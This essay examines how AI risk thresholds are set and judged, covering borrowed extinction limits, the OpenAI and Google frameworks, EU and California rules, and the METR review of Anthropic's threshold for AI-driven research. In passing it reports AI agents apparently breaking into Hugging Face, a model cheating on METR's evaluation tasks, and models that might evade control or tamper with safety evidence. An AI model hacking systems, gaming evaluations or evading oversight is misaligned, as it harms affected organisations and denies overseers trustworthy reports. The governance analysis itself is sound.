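Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, recommend that AI developers learn from nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries. That makes sense for procedures, but a numerical risk limit carries over less easily because it depends on what people get in return for the risk and whether they can avoid it. Airline passengers, for example, get the flight and can choose not to fly. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace today's limits to the first risk analyses of the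 Cold War, such as those for nuclear systems. They point out that nobody has yet agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, and they argue that the public should deliberate on how much harm to accept.

### Extinction under borrowed limits

A regulator could cap the yearly chance that an AI system kills everyone by borrowing the one-in-a-million level that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses for individual risk. If everyone dies together, each person's risk of death equals the probability of extinction, so the cap on extinction would also be one in a million per year.

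HSE's societal criterion allows 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, an average of 0.01 deaths a year. It says nothing about larger accidents, so the regulator has to extend it. The simplest way is in inverse proportion, which makes an accident with ten times the deaths ten times less frequent and keeps the average at 0.01. With 8 billion deaths, the allowed probability is

*0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²*

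or 1.25 in a trillion each year. This is 800,000 times stricter than the individual limit. The table adds two more limits from the same country.

| Borrowed limit | Allowed yearly probability of extinction | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's ceiling for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level for one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| HSE's societal criterion, extended | 1.25 in a trillion | 0.01 |
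| UK nuclear level for 100 deaths, extended | 0.125 in a trillion | 0.001 |

The gap arises because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people could die together. If 8 billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million annual risk of death, about 8,000 die each year and humanity survives. If they all share a single risk of that size, each person's risk is the same, but every year there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies.

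All of these calculations stretch the limits far beyond their intended use. Inspectors use the one-in-a-million level to decide when to stop asking a business for more precautions, and HSE never meant it to permit putting everyone at risk at once. The societal criterion applies to a single industrial site and refers to an accident with 50 deaths, whereas extinction would involve 160 million times as many. Extending the criterion in inverse proportion to the number of deaths is also a choice. Dutch planners have used a steeper rule, under which an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Extending HSE's criterion that way would make it about 160 million times stricter again. None of the limits accounts for people who would otherwise have been born later.

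The choice of method matters less if the actual risk is high. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which exceeds every limit in the table. However, the survey only measures opinion, and losing power is not the same as extinction. The choice of method would matter more if the risk were 1 in 100 million a year, which would meet both individual limits but exceed both societal ones.

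### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly set limits as capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, and seldom as a probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability of harm. A risk threshold might say that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. According to the paper, risk thresholds are more principled because they address the harm directly, but they are harder to evaluate reliably.

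The yearly chance of a disaster is harder to estimate than a model's capabilities. An analyst might multiply four numbers: how many groups would attempt to cause one, the share that would get past the model's safeguards, the share of those that would then succeed with the model's help, and the share of those that defenders would fail to stop. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. AI companies also don't have decades of accidents to check their estimates against, as aviation regulators do. But they can test a model's capabilities by giving it a set of hacking or research tasks and counting how many it completes.

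A capability threshold depends on a judgement about how much risk is too much, but nobody has to write that judgement down, so outsiders have no number to dispute. The risk can also change while the threshold stays the same. A model with the same hacking skills becomes less dangerous if hospitals and power companies fix their software, and more dangerous if thieves obtain a copy without safeguards. Nobody can add up capabilities in biology, hacking and AI research to find out whether the total risk is acceptable, either.

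Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use the risk thresholds more directly. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that thresholds already play a key role in AI regulation, but that it remains unclear which ones are appropriate or how to set them.

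### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, uses "critical capability levels" for machine learning research. In the table, Google's thresholds follow the wording of version 3.0 (September 2025), and their consequences follow version 3.1 (April 2026).

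| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Upper threshold | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI can do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
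| Consequence | Tighter security at High; at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | Adequate security, and an acceptable remaining risk before external release or high-risk internal use |

OpenAI and Google differ most in what they require at the highest risk level. OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. Google requires no such halt. It tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable for external release and high-risk internal use, but requires only adequate security for further development. This matters a great deal for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor without leaving the company. Google's test would cover that work only if Google counts it as high-risk internal use.

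OpenAI's promise is stricter, but two of its terms are hard to apply. What OpenAI calls its lagging indicator is a generation of improvement at five times the 2024 speed, for example in four weeks, with that pace lasting "several months". If that means three months, about three generations of models will have gone by before the indicator shows that the company has crossed the line. The leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has not explained how such an agent would differ from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks.

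The essay also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. METR, an outside evaluator, later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol but relied partly on OpenAI's own scores.

Google also relies on inside information. It reasons that outsiders might try harder than it does to misuse a model for hacking, so it has to test cautiously for that. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence. This is partly reasonable, since Google sees what its researchers achieve with the models, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

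Neither OpenAI nor Google states how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google requires an "acceptable level" of remaining risk and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches the security other companies apply to similar models. If every company did this, they could all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

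OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research also both measure the speed of research but not whether oversight keeps up with it. OpenAI says it worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify and deal with them. A fivefold speed-up with oversight that kept pace might be safer than a twofold one with unchanged oversight, yet only the fivefold speed-up would meet OpenAI's threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that is starting a project on recursive self-improvement, says there are still no agreed signals for when such behaviour should lead to closer monitoring.

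OpenAI's wording may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

### Limits in the EU and California

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, a company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, though it may add estimates of risk. At least one of the tiers must be one the model has not reached.

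The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this method is good enough. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, weaknesses in its safeguards, and improvements in the model after testing. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The code requires a limit on acceptable risk but lets the company choose it.

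California's SB 53, also from 2025, goes further in defining the harm. It calls a risk catastrophic if it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
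- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Faster AI research is not on this list, so it counts only if it leads to something that is.

HSE's societal criterion also uses the figure of 50 people, but it adds a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 has only the word "material" in place of a frequency. In ordinary English, one developer could read that as a chance of 1 in 100 and another as 1 in a million. SB 53 does fix the severity, which has already affected company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both sets of rules, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while "severe harm" in its own *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds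 of billions of dollars.

### How much evidence is enough

Even with a precise limit, someone has to decide when the evidence shows that a model is below it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision always involves a value judgement. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they tested the first atomic bomb.

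The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs L, and holding back a safe one costs D. Release has an expected cost of pL and holding back has one of (1 − p)D, so release is better only if

*p < D / (D + L)*

If a disaster would be 9 times as bad as a needless delay, the evidence is good enough once the probability that the model is unsafe is below 10%. If it would be 999 times as bad, that probability has to fall below 0.1%. Test results that leave a tester 98% sure that the model is safe are therefore enough in the first case but not in the second.

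Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and leave the decision to the people who have to act on it. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the same doubt about its safety could rule out one use but not the other, so no single laboratory verdict would suit both. On this view, the tester should report that p is 2% and let somebody else settle D and L.

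Rudner had expected this reply. He said that a scientist who reports 2% must already have decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, found further value judgements in the steps before any probability is estimated. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour raises the chance that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while not counting it raises the chance that they will allow a harmful one. METR faced the same kind of choice when deciding whether cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol counted as failure.

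Douglas argues that scientists' values can affect how much evidence they demand, but are not themselves evidence. A company may consider the cost of delay when it decides how thoroughly to test a model, but its wish to launch soon is no reason to think the model is safe.

Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth having, even if it can never be complete. METR came close to it by publishing a separate time horizon for each way of treating the cheating, so that readers could choose the one that fitted their concerns. Capability thresholds make this division harder. When a company announces only that a model is below the threshold, outsiders cannot separate what the tests found from how much doubt the company was willing to accept. With a risk threshold, testers could report a probability and a regulator could compare it with a published limit.

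### Who has to prove what

Who has the burden of proof matters more when the limit allows fewer failures. Suppose a model completes 300 independent test tasks without a serious failure. If it failed on 1% of tasks, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so testers can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Now suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 tasks. If the developer must show that the model is under the limit, development cannot continue on this evidence, because reaching the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. If critics must show that the model is over the limit, development continues, because the 300 tests include no failures they could cite.

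Aircraft makers face limits that no test programme could confirm directly, since a billion flight hours is more than 100,000 years. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they probably aren't for two copies of the same AI model.

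OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 show both ways of placing the burden of proof. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, people disagreed about whether the model behind them had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes one view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, replied that if the attack did not count as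 Critical, OpenAI had to "say much more" about how the threshold worked. The attack falls short of the first test, which requires flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems, but it looks much closer to meeting the second. As long as OpenAI waited for proof of danger, each ambiguity in the wording favoured continuing.

In August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and tightened controls before it had proof that the model had them. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has more generally treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of testing as showing the least that a model can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more later.

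The D in the formula is what is lost through this caution if the model turns out to be harmless. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Caution also needs a standard of proof, because nobody can completely rule out that a model has a given ability. Requiring certainty would stop all development, while letting each company decide how much doubt is reasonable might not stop any. A developer could instead commit in advance to treating a threshold as crossed whenever the probability is above, say, 5%, and publish its estimate. Outsiders could then dispute the 5% cutoff and the estimate separately.

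In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Every leading developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which addresses the worry about oversight more directly than a measure of research speed does. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and would give companies a common scale. But it measures capability, so they would still have to agree on how much behaviour a monitor may miss at each point on the scale.

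## How Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research was defined and declared met

In November 2026, days before its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic declared that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven research. The company had written that threshold, changed its wording twice since February, collected most of the evidence and made the judgement itself. METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company examining the evidence, but could publish only part of what it saw.

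### Three versions of one threshold

Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for AI research ability since October 2024. In March 2025 the company split this into a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

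Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, dropped an earlier commitment to pause, and replaced both thresholds with a single test. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would meet the threshold once Anthropic determined that the model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers noticed that the threshold could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or only that it doubles what each researcher gets done. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for the computing power to run their experiments, so productivity can double without progress doubling. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.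 Others at METR disagreed, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had already met the threshold on its easier reading, doubled productivity, by mid-2026.

In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic chose the harder reading and set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and it is plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, is a substantial cause.

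Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year. Two years of this multiply it by 81, so doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in one year, not by 18.

In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic added another baseline and asked for stronger signs that the acceleration would continue.

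| Version | What has to happen | Baseline | What the trend has to suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could fit two years of progress into one | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | Nothing specified |
| 3.1 (April) | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress | The rate it would expect without significant help from AI | Further acceleration is possible |
| 3.4 (July) | The same | That rate, and also the fastest rate over at least three model generations without such help | Further acceleration is likely |

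The extra baseline matters when other sources of progress slow down. Suppose that progress without AI's help falls from 10 points a year on some index to 5, while AI adds another 6. The total of 11 passes the April comparison because it is more than twice 5, but fails the July one because it is far less than twice 10. Anthropic reasoned that if a slowdown elsewhere keeps offsetting AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same pace. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

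That is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but it leaves out oversight. In the example, AI produces more than half of all progress, yet the acceleration test would never apply.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any change to its wording, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is to elect most of the board. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company that can change the contents at any time is mainly asking for trust. The burden of proof has also shifted. The 2024 version required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, whereas the 2026 versions treat the threshold for AI-driven research as met only when Anthropic determines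 that it is.

### The verdicts before November

The 2026 policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from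 automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on material the public could not see, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by then, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Much now depended on its estimate of how far AI had sped up its research.

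The public and private versions of the report presented that estimate differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR was right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within a few hundredths.

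In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In the amended version of its stock market prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach the point its policy calls dramatic acceleration. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the public prospectus to 26 October and the amendment to 2 November.

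### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published two documents on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. METR agrees that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are consistent because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

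The other document is the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

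The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

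METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

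METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had earlier reported in the system card for Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi concedes that someone with access to only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Claude Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

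The hardest question was how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed, with wide uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought that other causes had contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR gave very little weight to employees' own estimates of their productivity, because employees had put little effort into answering the informal polls and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

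### Whether 1.9 counts as a doubling

A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate of 1. If AI caused 80% of that increase, then AI on its own would have raised the rate to

*1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72*

which is less than double. At the upper end of METR's interval, the same sum gives 1 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 2.44, which is more than double. So on this reading the central estimate falls short, but METR's data cannot rule out that AI had doubled the rate.

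The policy asks a slightly different question, though. It compares the whole current rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained rate it achieved before such help. Let g be the current rate as a multiple of the earlier one, and let s be AI's share of the acceleration. Without AI the rate would be 1 + (1 − s)(g − 1), so the ratio for the first comparison is

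*g / (1 + (1 − s)(g − 1))*

The ratio for the second comparison is g if we take March 2024 to October 2025 as the fastest earlier period. With s at 80%, METR's figures give the following.

| | Lower bound | Central estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate against the earlier rate (g) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Earlier rate plus AI's share of the increase | 1.4 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Estimated current rate without AI | 1.1 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
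| Current rate against the rate without AI | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.06 |

Both ratios have to reach 2. The central estimate falls slightly short against the earlier rate and further short against the rate without AI. The upper bound passes both comparisons, but only barely against the rate without AI. If AI's share is 80%, g would have to be about 2.67 for an observed doubling under the policy. Even if AI had caused all of the acceleration, 1.9 would be slightly too low.

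The baselines are also open to dispute, and correcting them could raise one ratio and lower the other. AI already helped with some research before October 2025, so progress without it would have been slower than METR's baseline. If AI accounted for a tenth of progress in that period and still contributes at least that much, today's rate without AI would be 1.08 instead of 1.18, and the ratio would rise from 1.61 to 1.76. But if an earlier generation of models had improved 20% faster than METR's baseline for long enough to count as sustained progress, the other ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. Combining 1.9 with 80% is also rough, because the 1.9 rate is an average since October 2025, while the 80% share describes the situation a year later.

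None of this settles whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. If AI's contribution is growing, as METR believes, progress was probably faster at the end of the period than the average for the year, and it could be faster still over the next few models. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

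This makes it easier to defend the personal view of METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that, based on the study and the policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The central figures don't quite show an observed doubling, but the policy does not require one, and an overall judgement of "around twice" makes it hard to justify forecasting less than double in future. But a forecast is much easier to adjust than a measurement. A company could delay the verdict for months by predicting a bottleneck, and outsiders would need to see its evidence to dispute the forecast.

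### The dispute over redactions

Most of that evidence is missing from the published study. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR was also free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

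Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

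McCandlish's argument for withholding material is strong when the material is a training method that a rival could copy, but weaker when it is evidence that mostly shows how fast progress is. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. According to thezvi, the redactions extend to METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would most need that analysis to judge whether to expect a doubling. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer. Under the policy, he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

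Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence for it. METR grants that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. They have some reason to rely on it, since METR takes no money from Anthropic and had already criticised the company's reasoning in May. But METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the study, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. Publishing that material might not have produced agreement, but it would have let other specialists try to interpret it themselves.

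Anthropic's spending has also drawn criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in thezvi, includes a list of objections by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, among them $500 billion in deals for computing power and massive internal spending on compute to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied to Calvin at length and treated these items as ordinary. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's 10 November filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with much of this extending as far as 2045.

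Calvin objects to Anthropic's conduct, which does not affect METR's estimate. A company that asks its industry to slow down while paying to speed up its own research can be accused of inconsistency, whatever the exact rate. The spending also exposes a difficulty in the policy, which treats automation and "increased compute" as separate causes of progress even though AI agents need compute to do research. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many agents and progress speeds up, someone has to decide whether to attribute the speedup to automation, which counts towards the threshold, or to compute, which does not.

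### The declaration and what it required

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and, in its system card, judged the model to be below the threshold. A day later the company amended its prospectus again. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays reporting by Gizmodo, Anthropic wrote in the new text that it should now be considered to have met the threshold. The company based this on the overall pace of its progress and what it expected from future models, not on a new discovery or any system that could already improve itself autonomously.

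The two verdicts are compatible under the July wording, because a company can expect its pace to double without having a model that is responsible for the doubling. They would have been harder to reconcile under the February wording, which tested what "a model" could do. Anthropic also deserves some credit for being willing to act on a forecast, because a doubling could be observed only after progress had already sped up.

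The declaration brings into play the strictest part of the policy, which lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April;
- carry out its "eyes on everything" plan for monitoring AI development;
- test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
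- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together;
- report on its progress, with outside review.

The first four are demanding, but the policy sets no deadline for them. It calls the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap public targets that the company will grade itself against, not "hard commitments".

Outside review becomes mandatory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. Anthropic must show the reviewer everything it legally can and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. This would give outsiders a better check than they had in August, when the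 public and private reports differed.

A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's declaration was about the pace of progress and future models, and it judged its newest released model to be below the threshold. It could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but has no model for which the policy requires a review. The policy does not say what happens in that case. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could resolve the question by requesting a review, which it has had the power to do since April.

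The policy also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry at this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by the most powerful states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, using evidence that would hold up even if AI systems had tampered with some of it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

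Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both dependent on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find, since OpenAI reports rapid progress towards an automated researcher. Without that evidence, and if some competitor with such a model lacks strong precautions, neither promise applies, and Anthropic may continue development after meeting its own threshold.

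## When a gain stops being worth the risk

A company that is free to continue past its own threshold still has to decide whether each further improvement is worth making. A fixed risk limit rules out the most dangerous steps but gives no guidance on the rest. Economists would compare the gain from the next improvement with the risk it adds, and ignore whatever came before.

### The marginal rule

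With λ as the exchange rate between gain and risk, a further step is worth taking as long as

*extra gain > λ × extra risk*

The three changes to a training run can be treated as successive steps. Moving from no change to A saves 10 points and adds 0.1 points of risk, or 100 points saved per point of risk. Moving from A to B saves another 20 and adds 0.9 points of risk, or about 22 per point. Moving from B to C also saves another 20 but adds 4 points of risk, or only 5 per point. Someone with λ at 10 should therefore stop at B. Looking only at C's totals would obscure this, because saving 50 points for 5 points of risk appears to break even, although the step from B to C is a net loss of 20.

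The rule works if each step offers a worse trade-off between benefit and risk than the one before. Self-improvement may not follow that pattern, because a minor improvement to research tools can make the next improvement much larger. At λ = 10, a step that saves 2 points and adds 0.5 points of risk fails the test, because its weighted risk is 5. If it makes possible a second step that saves 30 points and adds another 0.5 points of risk, the two together save 32 points against a weighted risk of 10 and should go ahead. A developer therefore has to look more than one step ahead, but almost any step can look worthwhile if someone promises that the next will make up for it.

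The gain needed to justify a given risk can also rise over time. Each success gives people more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to be more careful about the next step.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) builds a model around this effect. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate g but has a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, so a "year" stands for an amount of AI use rather than a period of time, and survivors keep the final level of consumption forever.

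Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consumption c, with death counting as zero. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to utility and costs δ × u(c) in expected loss of life. It is worth continuing as long as

*v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))*

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones assumes a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v is now about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the AI should run until people are rich enough that v reaches 10.

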